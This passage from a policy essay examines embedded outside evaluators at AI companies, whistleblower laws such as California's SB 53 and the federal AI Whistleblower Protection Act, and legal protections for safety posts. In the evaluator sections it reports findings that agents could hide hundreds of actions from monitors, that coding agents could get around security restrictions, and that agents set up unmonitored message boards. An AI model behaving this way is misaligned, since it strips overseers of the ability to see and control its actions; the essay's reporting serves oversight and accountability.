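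These pressures can distort the checking even if nobody lies. A researcher who has argued against three launches, all of which went well, may sincerely decide that a fourth worry isn't worth arguing over. People who can't accept the company's risks tend to leave or never apply, so those who remain will, on average, find the risks easier to accept than other experts would. The company can then truthfully say that its own safety staff support a launch. Outsiders also have no good way to recognise the staff who resist these pressures. Companies hire outside auditors even if their own accountants are excellent, because investors can't tell whether those accountants are too frightened to report problems.

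Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Anthropic's own safety staff would fail the second condition, and those with shares would fail both.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they measure model use. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But it can't study a company that won't let it in. METR and Redwood Research said that in drafting, editing and redacting their report on the Hugging Face break-in, they had been influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent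 reviews*. They stood by their findings, but they were under a milder version of the pressure on an employee who wants to keep a job.

Confidentiality agreements limit evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

### What evaluators may see and publish

An embedded evaluator is a member of an outside organisation who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". As late as 5 October, both companies were asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' sources. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe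 all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers signed a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators, including control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions. Other evaluators have much narrower rights, as the terms of five arrangements show.

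| Evaluator | Work | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people assess risks from inside the company | No customer data, legally privileged material or, as a rule, model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, 2026 | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | A narrow task | Anthropic must approve publication |
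| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | One researcher from each attacked the monitoring system | Escorts on site; access to some technical staff | A broad public summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people spend four months studying whether models work against their developers | OpenAI approves the staff they speak to and can withhold some information | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
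| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | A six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture matters because a model's design can determine whether it writes its reasoning down. Balesni and Korbak wanted OpenAI to avoid designs that hide this reasoning. An evaluator who can't see the next model's design may not learn that its reasoning has become unreadable until the company has trained it. But Anthropic's fear of leaks is reasonable, since a design is easy to remember and valuable to competitors.

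The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that in the July pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents, which write and run code, to get around security restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The public got a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. In March, a METR employee found several new flaws in Anthropic's monitoring during a similar three-week exercise. At OpenAI, two people found faults in three weeks that its much larger staff had missed, which is strong evidence that a fresh look helps. But none of these agreements is known to let an evaluator delay a release, so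 the findings don't show that outsiders can stop anything.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will study, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control. It can publicly explain the limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than the one it had proposed. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a check on whether the company's tests pick up deception, manipulation and cheating. According to thezvi, OpenAI and Transluce also plan about eight weeks of further work in early 2027, this time with information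 on how test results affect release decisions. That would be the first of these projects to directly examine whether safety staff's findings change anything.

Critics said these terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves who is on the evaluation teams and can choose which staff the evaluators talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to talk to one another. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

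OpenAI's motives for the agreements may matter less than their terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that it and other AI companies had made to President Trump in September. California sued OpenAI on the day of the announcement, too late to have caused agreements that took weeks to negotiate, but outside pressure in general probably helped. If so, the evaluators could lose some of their access when the pressure eases, because neither the accord nor Altman's promise has legal force.

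Redactions can be a problem even when a company is generous with access. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff saw internal data, interviewed employees and estimated that progress had roughly doubled. They could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair safety argument, and the redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets. Readers can see that METR stands behind the estimate, but they can't repeat most of the reasoning.

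### Why evaluators need employees who can talk

Even with full access, an outside evaluator may need employees to explain what to look for. METR learned from several OpenAI researchers that the company's agents had been setting up message boards since May. Someone who searched only the July records would have dated the start of the problem two months too late. METR also relied partly on interviews with key employees when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025. Von Arx wants interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing".

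*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) examines how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety policy. It divides the evidence into four kinds: structural (such as organisation charts), procedural (such as internal reports), operational (such as staff interviews) and technical (such as code and monitoring systems). A company can pass a structural check with a good organisation chart. Under that chart, a safety researcher may have the right to see test results before launch, but only someone who was there can report that the results arrived an hour before the meeting.

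They point to research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with upper management, but they also list self-censorship by employees as an obstacle. Whether employees speak openly probably depends on how private the conversation is. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company appoint a liaison to save everyone time, which is sensible for arranging meetings but would be harmful if the liaison also sat in on interviews. The Indian Express reported that AI companies had discussed having employees observe the evaluators. A researcher is unlikely to report that a manager ignored a test result if the manager's colleague is in the room.

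Reading internal messages would not entirely solve this. If METR could search Slack, it might learn a lot in the first month. After that, engineers who expected an outsider to read their doubts might stop writing them down, which would also hide them from colleagues. Evaluators would do better to combine the written record with private interviews, which METR proposed in October.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a team skipped a test to meet a deadline, there may be no record for Apollo to find. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee who is mistaken or has a grudge, and the right to report a refusal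 gives the company some reason to answer. But an engineer whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance may never tell Apollo, because the company has to be involved first. The October dismissals, whatever their cause, gave staff another reason to keep quiet.

Homewood and colleagues also take the companies' worries about leaks seriously. They cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Their remedies include tracking which files reviewers open and giving each reviewer access only to what their task requires, both of which a company can do without listening to interviews.

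The four projects at OpenAI mostly test models and safeguards. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, as a compliance review would. An evaluator could therefore find that a monitor works well and never learn that executives had refused for months to switch it on.

### A record of objections

A record of how often leaders accepted safety staff's recommendations would help compare the three routes, but only if it also showed who raised each problem first and when. Suppose OpenAI's safety staff asked for ten delays in the year before the Hugging Face break-in and ten in the year after. If leaders accepted two of the first ten and nine of the second ten, the staff got most of their influence from the break-in. If leaders accepted seven and then nine, the staff had most of their influence before the break-in, and the case for keeping them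 is much stronger.

The list should include what the company gave up by accepting each recommendation. Rewording a safety report is a much smaller concession than postponing a launch by a month, and a company could reach a high acceptance rate by agreeing to all the minor requests. The list should also include objections that individual employees put in writing before a decision, as well as the recommendations that reached leaders. Staff tend to drop an objection early when they know they will lose, so a committee may pass on only the ones it expects leaders to accept.

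To test whether resignations change leaders' decisions, it is useful to compare refused objections that someone resigned over with refused objections that no one resigned over. If leaders reversed themselves within three months on six out of ten of the first group but only one out of ten of the second, resigning probably works. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people may resign over issues that are about to become public anyway, and the publicity could cause the reversal.

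For outside evaluators, the record should show which faults they found first, which ones employees pointed out to them, and which ones employees had already reported to managers without result. The first group would show what outsiders add through their own skill. A large third group would mean that employees already knew about the problems, and that managers acted only when they heard about them from someone they could not dismiss. The record should also show whether the employees who objected still had the same job and access a year later.

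## Laws that protect employees who report AI dangers

Wallen Lawson could sue the paint company PPG because he had reported something he believed to be illegal. Safety staff at an AI company are often in a weaker position. No US law requires a company to keep its models' reasoning readable or to spend a minimum number of days testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon. An employee who objects to a decision on either matter may be right about a serious danger but unable to name a law that anyone has broken.

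In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who saw the risk of the Hugging Face break-in beforehand and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether anything would have protected that employee. The main federal law on warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger covers only government employees, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts.

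### Kokotajlo's shares and the Right to Warn letter

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, although he risked losing shares he had already earned, which Sayidali and colleagues value at nearly $2 million. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed, which helps explain why outsiders did not know about it until Kelsey Piper described it in Vox that May. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to cancel shares and was embarrassed by it. Within days OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

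This was mostly the result of bad publicity, and the law played little part. US securities rules forbid contracts that stop people from reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July anonymous whistleblowers complained to it about OpenAI's agreements. But those rules cover breaches of securities law, and a dangerous model may not involve one. Also that July, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and promised not to enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

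On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away shares or other benefits that a person has already earned.
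2. It will set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let people raise these concerns with the same bodies or in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

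Letting employees publish confidential information was much the most contentious request. Neither California's law nor the main federal bill protects it.

### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The protection probably covers a researcher who works on chain-of-thought monitoring, but not a product engineer who happens to read the same logs.

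These employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's safety rules. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The most important safety rule requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Employees may report a violation even if it doesn't involve a catastrophic danger.

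The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, so an honest mistake can still be protected. Reports may go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, one of the employee's managers, or a colleague in a similar safety job who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists, METR or the general public. The company may not use a contract to prevent these reports, and it may not retaliate against an employee who makes one.

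An employee who sues must meet the contributing-factor test. A judge can order temporary relief, such as reinstating the employee, once there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The judge must consider whether the company's action would frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This resembles part of what the Right to Warn letter requested, but it doesn't cover former employees.

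### The federal bill

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of their job or the company's size. The bill protects reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, so a cleaner's complaint about an unlocked server room could qualify. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies would also fit that clause.

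The bill would also protect reports of what it calls AI violations, which are breaches of federal law connected with AI and failures "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not be illegal or threaten 50 lives, and the employee needs only a reasonable belief that a violation occurred. Employees could report to a manager, a colleague with power to act, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress.

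An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could remove these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

The bill's supporters see that last clause as important because of what happened at OpenAI. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office argued that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage disclosures, and reported that 22 groups had written in support of the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.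 In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The House version has been in committee since May 2025, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the committee has not yet met to amend it and vote on it.

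If Congress doesn't pass the whistleblower bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. On 1 December lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill, and much of the argument was about selling AI chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but that may not change the whistleblower bill's chances much, since it already has sponsors in both parties and the obstacle so far has been getting a vote.

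### Europe, New York and Anthropic's draft

The European Union protects whistleblowers through a 2019 directive that each member country has written into its own law. Since August 2026, the directive has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects employees and many others, including contractors, job applicants, former staff and colleagues who help with a report. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They may also go public if the authority has not acted in time, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove it had a good reason for its action.

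The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of law, so it would not normally cover a report of a danger that broke no rule. The AI Act narrows this gap because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Cutting a safety test short could therefore be a breach. But many of the people who run these tests work in California or London, and it is unclear how much an EU country's employment law could protect them.

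New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models that takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower clause comparable to California's. The state has less need for one because its general labour law already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law also covers former employees and many contractors. Workers must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body.

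Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers, among other duties. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. California's law uses the same figures. If the whistleblower clause used them too, it would be much narrower than Grassley's bill.

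| Law or bill | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53's safety rules | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Quick court orders; legal fees |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not passed | Present and former employees and independent contractors | Security lapses; breaches of federal law; a poor response to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, colleagues with power to act, regulators, Congress | Job back; double lost pay; compensation |
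| EU directive with the AI Act, in force | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, authorities, sometimes the public | Interim relief and compensation under national law |
| New York's general labour law, in force | Present and former employees and many contractors | Breaches of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Job back; lost pay; damages |
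| Anthropic's draft bill, not introduced | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Some federal proposals could weaken California's law even if they never mention whistleblowers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable models, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Anthropic's draft would also override some state rules. If Congress cancelled California's duty to follow a published safety framework, employees could no longer report a breach of that duty, and only the route with the 50-person threshold would be left. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, now wants to keep state laws that are more protective, which would avoid this problem.

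### An evaluator who objects to a shortened test

Suppose an evaluator at a large AI company in San Francisco has three weeks to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. After four days, the model has given useful advice on two of the ten hardest steps. Her manager stops the test so the model can launch on time. She emails him that the model might have crossed the company's danger threshold if the test had continued. Twelve days later, he moves her, at the same pay, to a team that checks whether a shopping assistant quotes the right prices.

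SB 53 covers employees like her, and she told a person with authority over her. A court would probably accept that the move harmed her. SB 53 forbids retaliation without listing its forms, and US courts have treated transfers as retaliation even when the pay stayed the same. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a forklift operator whose employer had moved her to harder, dirtier work after she complained of sex discrimination. The Court asked whether such a move might deter a reasonable worker from complaining. That case was about a different law, but an evaluator who expected to lose her work on frontier models might well keep quiet. Harm would be harder to prove if the manager had left her in her job but stopped inviting her to meetings.

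The danger is harder to prove. She has two worrying results and doesn't know what the other 17 days of testing would have shown. The company's lawyers would argue that an unfinished test doesn't reveal a specific danger, let alone one that could kill more than 50 people. If the first four days had turned up nothing, the lawyers would probably win on this point. An evaluator who objects to a shortened test is often complaining that nobody knows how dangerous the model is, and a law that protects only reports of a specific danger is poorly suited to that complaint.

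She would do better to argue that the company broke its own framework. If it promised a three-week test, or slower expert tests whenever early results were unclear, she could report the broken promise without estimating how many people might die. If it promised only "appropriate" testing, she would find it much harder to show that the promise was broken. This gives companies a bad incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because each precise promise is one more that employees could report them for breaking.

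The federal bill's ban on discriminating "in any other manner" over terms of employment would probably cover her reassignment too. The threshold of 50 people would not apply, but she would still need to reasonably believe that there was a substantial and specific danger and that the company had not responded appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the condition about the company's response. They argue that it would make employees prove two things, and that the company could point to any response, however cosmetic.

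They probably overstate the first problem, because the bill protects an employee who reports what she "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. Their second point seems right. The company could say that it had run automated tests and added a filter, and she would have to explain why it was reasonable to think this wasn't enough. No court has interpreted the phrase in a whistleblower law, so her lawyer could not tell her in advance how strong her case was.

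The remedies would also do little for her, because the bill awards double back pay and she lost no pay. If the company had instead fired her from a $400,000-a-year job and she had been out of work for nine months, she would get $600,000 plus interest. That might still not cover her shares. Gitau and colleagues point out that courts have not settled whether employees can recover shares they had not yet fully earned, and want the bill to include them explicitly.

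She most wants her old job back, preferably before the launch. SB 53's temporary orders could help her get it, and Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include something similar. Without such orders, she might wait 180 days before she can go to court. Delay would be even worse for a researcher on a work visa. Someone on the common H-1B visa generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find a new employer, change status or leave the country. Gitau and colleagues also suggest protecting employees against threats to their immigration status.

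### Who California leaves out

Journalists and whistleblower advocates soon criticised SB 53 for protecting too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also says the law falls short, but credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies tell employees their rights.

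Employees outside the group protected by SB 53 keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, and may use it to report violations of SB 53. A product engineer who reports that the company has broken its safety framework therefore has some protection. But the engineer is not protected for warning of a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule, and has no right to use the anonymous reporting channel. Lawmakers explained in the act why they wanted to spare smaller companies, but gave no reason for leaving out most employees of the large ones.

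The federal bill and SB 53 would probably not protect people who work for outside evaluators, because they are not the AI company's employees or contractors. If an evaluator from METR found that a company had misreported a test result, the company could end the evaluator's access or ask METR to send someone else. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the federal bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This small change becomes more important as companies let outside evaluators into their offices.

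SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It probably covered Korbak and Balesni, because they worked on monitoring. Balesni said he had taken his proposal on models that hide their reasoning to a senior executive. That executive could be someone to whom the law protects reports, but Balesni would also have to show that he had warned of a specific and substantial danger. The law would not protect Korbak's conversations with METR or Wang's signature on an open letter. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, which could matter to staff on classified projects.

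### Thirty whistleblowers

Nobody yet has good data on AI whistleblowers, so researchers look to other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases that Beri drew at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one compiled by the Government Accountability Project and the other by Wikipedia. The cases began between 1978 and 2020 and came from 15 industries. Beri spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 facts about the person, the employer, the wrongdoing and what followed.

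Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure includes only clear cases, and the higher one also includes every unclear case. Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30% of them, and reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57%, though it helped a few. At least 90% were insiders. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to an outside party. This suggests that many people go outside only after internal reports have failed, so the list of permitted outside recipients is an important part of any law.

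The sample is small and, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, unrepresentative. Even if it were representative, 17 clear cases of retaliation among 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%. Like the fraud study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, theirs probably misses people whose managers quietly fixed the problem. It also favours famous cases, so the finding that only 13% sought anonymity is weak evidence about whistleblowers in general.

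Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the fine, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC pays 10% to 30%, and they suggest more for AI because its researchers give up such lucrative careers. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward. A reward of this kind also requires a fine, so an employee who reported a danger would receive nothing if no law had been broken. Even if the company were fined, the reward might be too small. The largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and 30% of that is $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo put at risk.

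### What companies promise

Later in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. The policy offers an anonymous hotline, bans retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared seven leading AI companies in the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

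Anthropic put its main promises in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy, and the company promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. The second promise is quite close to the first principle of the Right to Warn letter, and goes further than SB 53 because it covers public statements.

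Companies can rewrite such promises, as Anthropic did with its pledge to stop training, and they investigate complaints about themselves. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is a bit firmer. Under its safety chapter, companies should not retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks from the company's models. The code therefore covers dangers as well as breaches of the law, which makes it broader than the directive in this respect.

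Korbak, Balesni and Wang asked OpenAI for written rules. These would be most useful if they covered specific cases, such as whether an employee may use Signal to talk to an outside evaluator and who has to approve it.

### The case against wider protection

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. The federal bill would let an employee describe an unreleased model to any of the 535 members of Congress without telling the company, and the member's staff would probably hear about it too. A leaked design could also speed up other developers' work, which is why Anthropic argued for redacting METR's evidence.

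The worry about leaks is a weaker objection to SB 53, which limits outside reports to public authorities. California also exempts these reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing one on. The worry applies mainly to public disclosure, which Gitau and colleagues would protect when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. An employee may misjudge either condition, and nobody can undo the publication.

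Existing trade secret law leaves employees at risk when they report dangers that break no law. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who confidentially give a trade secret to the government to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not mention dangers that are legal. The federal bill protects only "lawful" acts, so a company could try to argue that an employee who revealed a secret design to warn of such a danger had no protection. Congress could close this gap with one sentence of legislation.

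Unfounded reports are another drawback of these laws. An employee who sees only one part of a project may think a problem is being hidden when it is already known and solved. Someone who expects to be fired for poor work may also file a report to become harder to dismiss. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have held a grudge, usually alongside moral reasons, although their reports were successful.

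Beri and Baker answer that an office can cope with many bad reports as long as few of them lead to penalties. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 whistleblowers. But critics say only 30 to 50 employees sift these tips, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each. An AI office would need people who can tell a dangerous test result from an ordinary one, and AI companies pay such people very well. A bad report would do limited damage under SB 53 or the federal bill, because neither lets an employee stop a launch by filing one.

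The harm to trust within teams is harder to measure. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned of this harm in a public reply to the Right to Warn letter. He thought product staff would stop inviting safety colleagues to sensitive meetings if those colleagues might later publish what they heard. He accepted that some whistleblower protection was sensible, but thought the letter would leave far too much to each person's judgement.

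Achiam's point counts against public disclosure, but it may also count against protecting only safety staff. SB 53 gives most other employees no special protection for warning of a catastrophic danger, so a product manager who wants to avoid a report can leave the safety researcher out of the meeting. Excluding the researcher would achieve much less if everyone at the meeting were protected.

### Early use

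No public court ruling has yet applied SB 53's whistleblower rules. Devin Kim, the engineer suing xAI over Grok, says the company fired him in September 2025, more than three months before the rules took effect, so he has to rely on older law.

Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report on employee disclosures. The report will contain only anonymised totals and leave out anything that could identify an employee, so it may contain very little information in a year with only two or three disclosures. A low number would also be hard to interpret, because employees might be afraid to report dangers or not know that they can.

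The companies have better information because their directors must receive any anonymous internal reports every quarter. By December 2026, OpenAI's board should therefore have seen any that employees submitted in the first three quarters of the year.

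## Rules that protect the safety post itself

A judge can order an AI company to give an evaluator her old job back, but the order does little if the company has since abolished the job. Whistleblower laws also don't stop a company from breaking up a safety team in which nobody has complained. Some older industries have rules that apply before a safety post is lost. A few of these rules make it hard to remove the person who holds the post, and Britain's nuclear industry must show, before it reorganises, that the safety work will still get done.

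### Data protection officers

Many organisations in the European Union must have a data protection officer, who checks whether they obey the law on personal data. *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer*, part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires the employer to involve the officer in data protection issues in good time and to provide the resources and access the work requires. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may have other duties only if they don't create a conflict of interest.

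An employer can still dismiss the officer for some other reason, such as a reorganisation. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a dismissal in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, made its head of legal affairs its data protection officer in February 2018, then gave her notice in July because it was outsourcing both jobs. The court held that the GDPR forbids only dismissals connected with the officer's tasks.

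German law still protected her. If the law requires a company to have an officer, the company can end that person's employment only for a cause serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, and this protection lasts for a year after the person stops being the officer. The lower German courts had found that restructuring was not such a cause. The EU court allowed Germany to keep its stricter rule, as long as companies could still dismiss an officer who was unqualified or failed to do the job.

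If lawmakers copied the GDPR's rule for AI, a company could dissolve a safety team and say it was streamlining, and people would argue about its motive, as they do over OpenAI's dismissals. Under the German rule, the motive would hardly matter, because even a genuine reorganisation isn't a good enough reason for dismissal.

A law can also restrict an employer from removing someone from a protected post but still let it end that person's employment. The University of Liechtenstein ended the employment of its data protection officer, Rainer Silbernagl, although his work was faultless and was not the reason, according to the European Commission's *Written Observations* (2025). Liechtenstein's Supreme Court thought the university needed just cause. The Constitutional Court disagreed, because the national rule covered his removal as officer but not the end of his employment for reasons unconnected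 to that role. The EFTA Court, which interprets such rules for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, gave its opinion in December 2025 (*Rainer Silbernagl v Universität Liechtenstein* (2025)). Poland's data protection authority, UODO, says in *Rules on termination of employment with a DPO need to be clarified* (2026) that countries may let employers end an officer's employment without just cause, provided the reason isn't the officer's work. It wants Poland to write clearer protection into its own law.

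The remedy can also be small. A Brussels court found that an employer had broken Article 38 because it could not prove that its dismissal of a data protection officer was unconnected with the officer's role. The court awarded the three months' salary the officer had asked for, according to Altius' *Three months’ protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* (2025). For someone earning €200,000 a year, that is €50,000, which is unlikely to deter a company in a hurry to release a model.

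German courts can go further and declare the removal invalid. KPMG Law describes a university hospital that removed its officer partly over a wrong assessment in 2007 that had cost it several hundred thousand euros. The court essentially sided with the officer. Protection this strong will sometimes leave an employer with an officer it sincerely thinks is bad at the job.

### A bank's head of risk

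Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank, until he lost his job in 2004. He later told Parliament that he had warned the bank's leaders about its aggressive sales culture. HBOS said it had eliminated his role in a reorganisation, and its auditor, KPMG, investigated his claims and rejected them. The bank needed a rescue in 2008. The dispute looks much like the later ones at AI companies, although the bank's collapse doesn't prove that he lost his job for his warnings.

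*Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) protects a similar position in EU banks, the head of risk. A bank may not remove this person without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role, meaning the people who oversee the executives. The head of risk must be an independent senior manager with direct access to that board. The risk department must be independent of the business it checks and have enough authority and resources.

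The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extended this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit, and countries had to apply it from 11 January 2026. The directive also forbids banks from combining internal audit with any other department.

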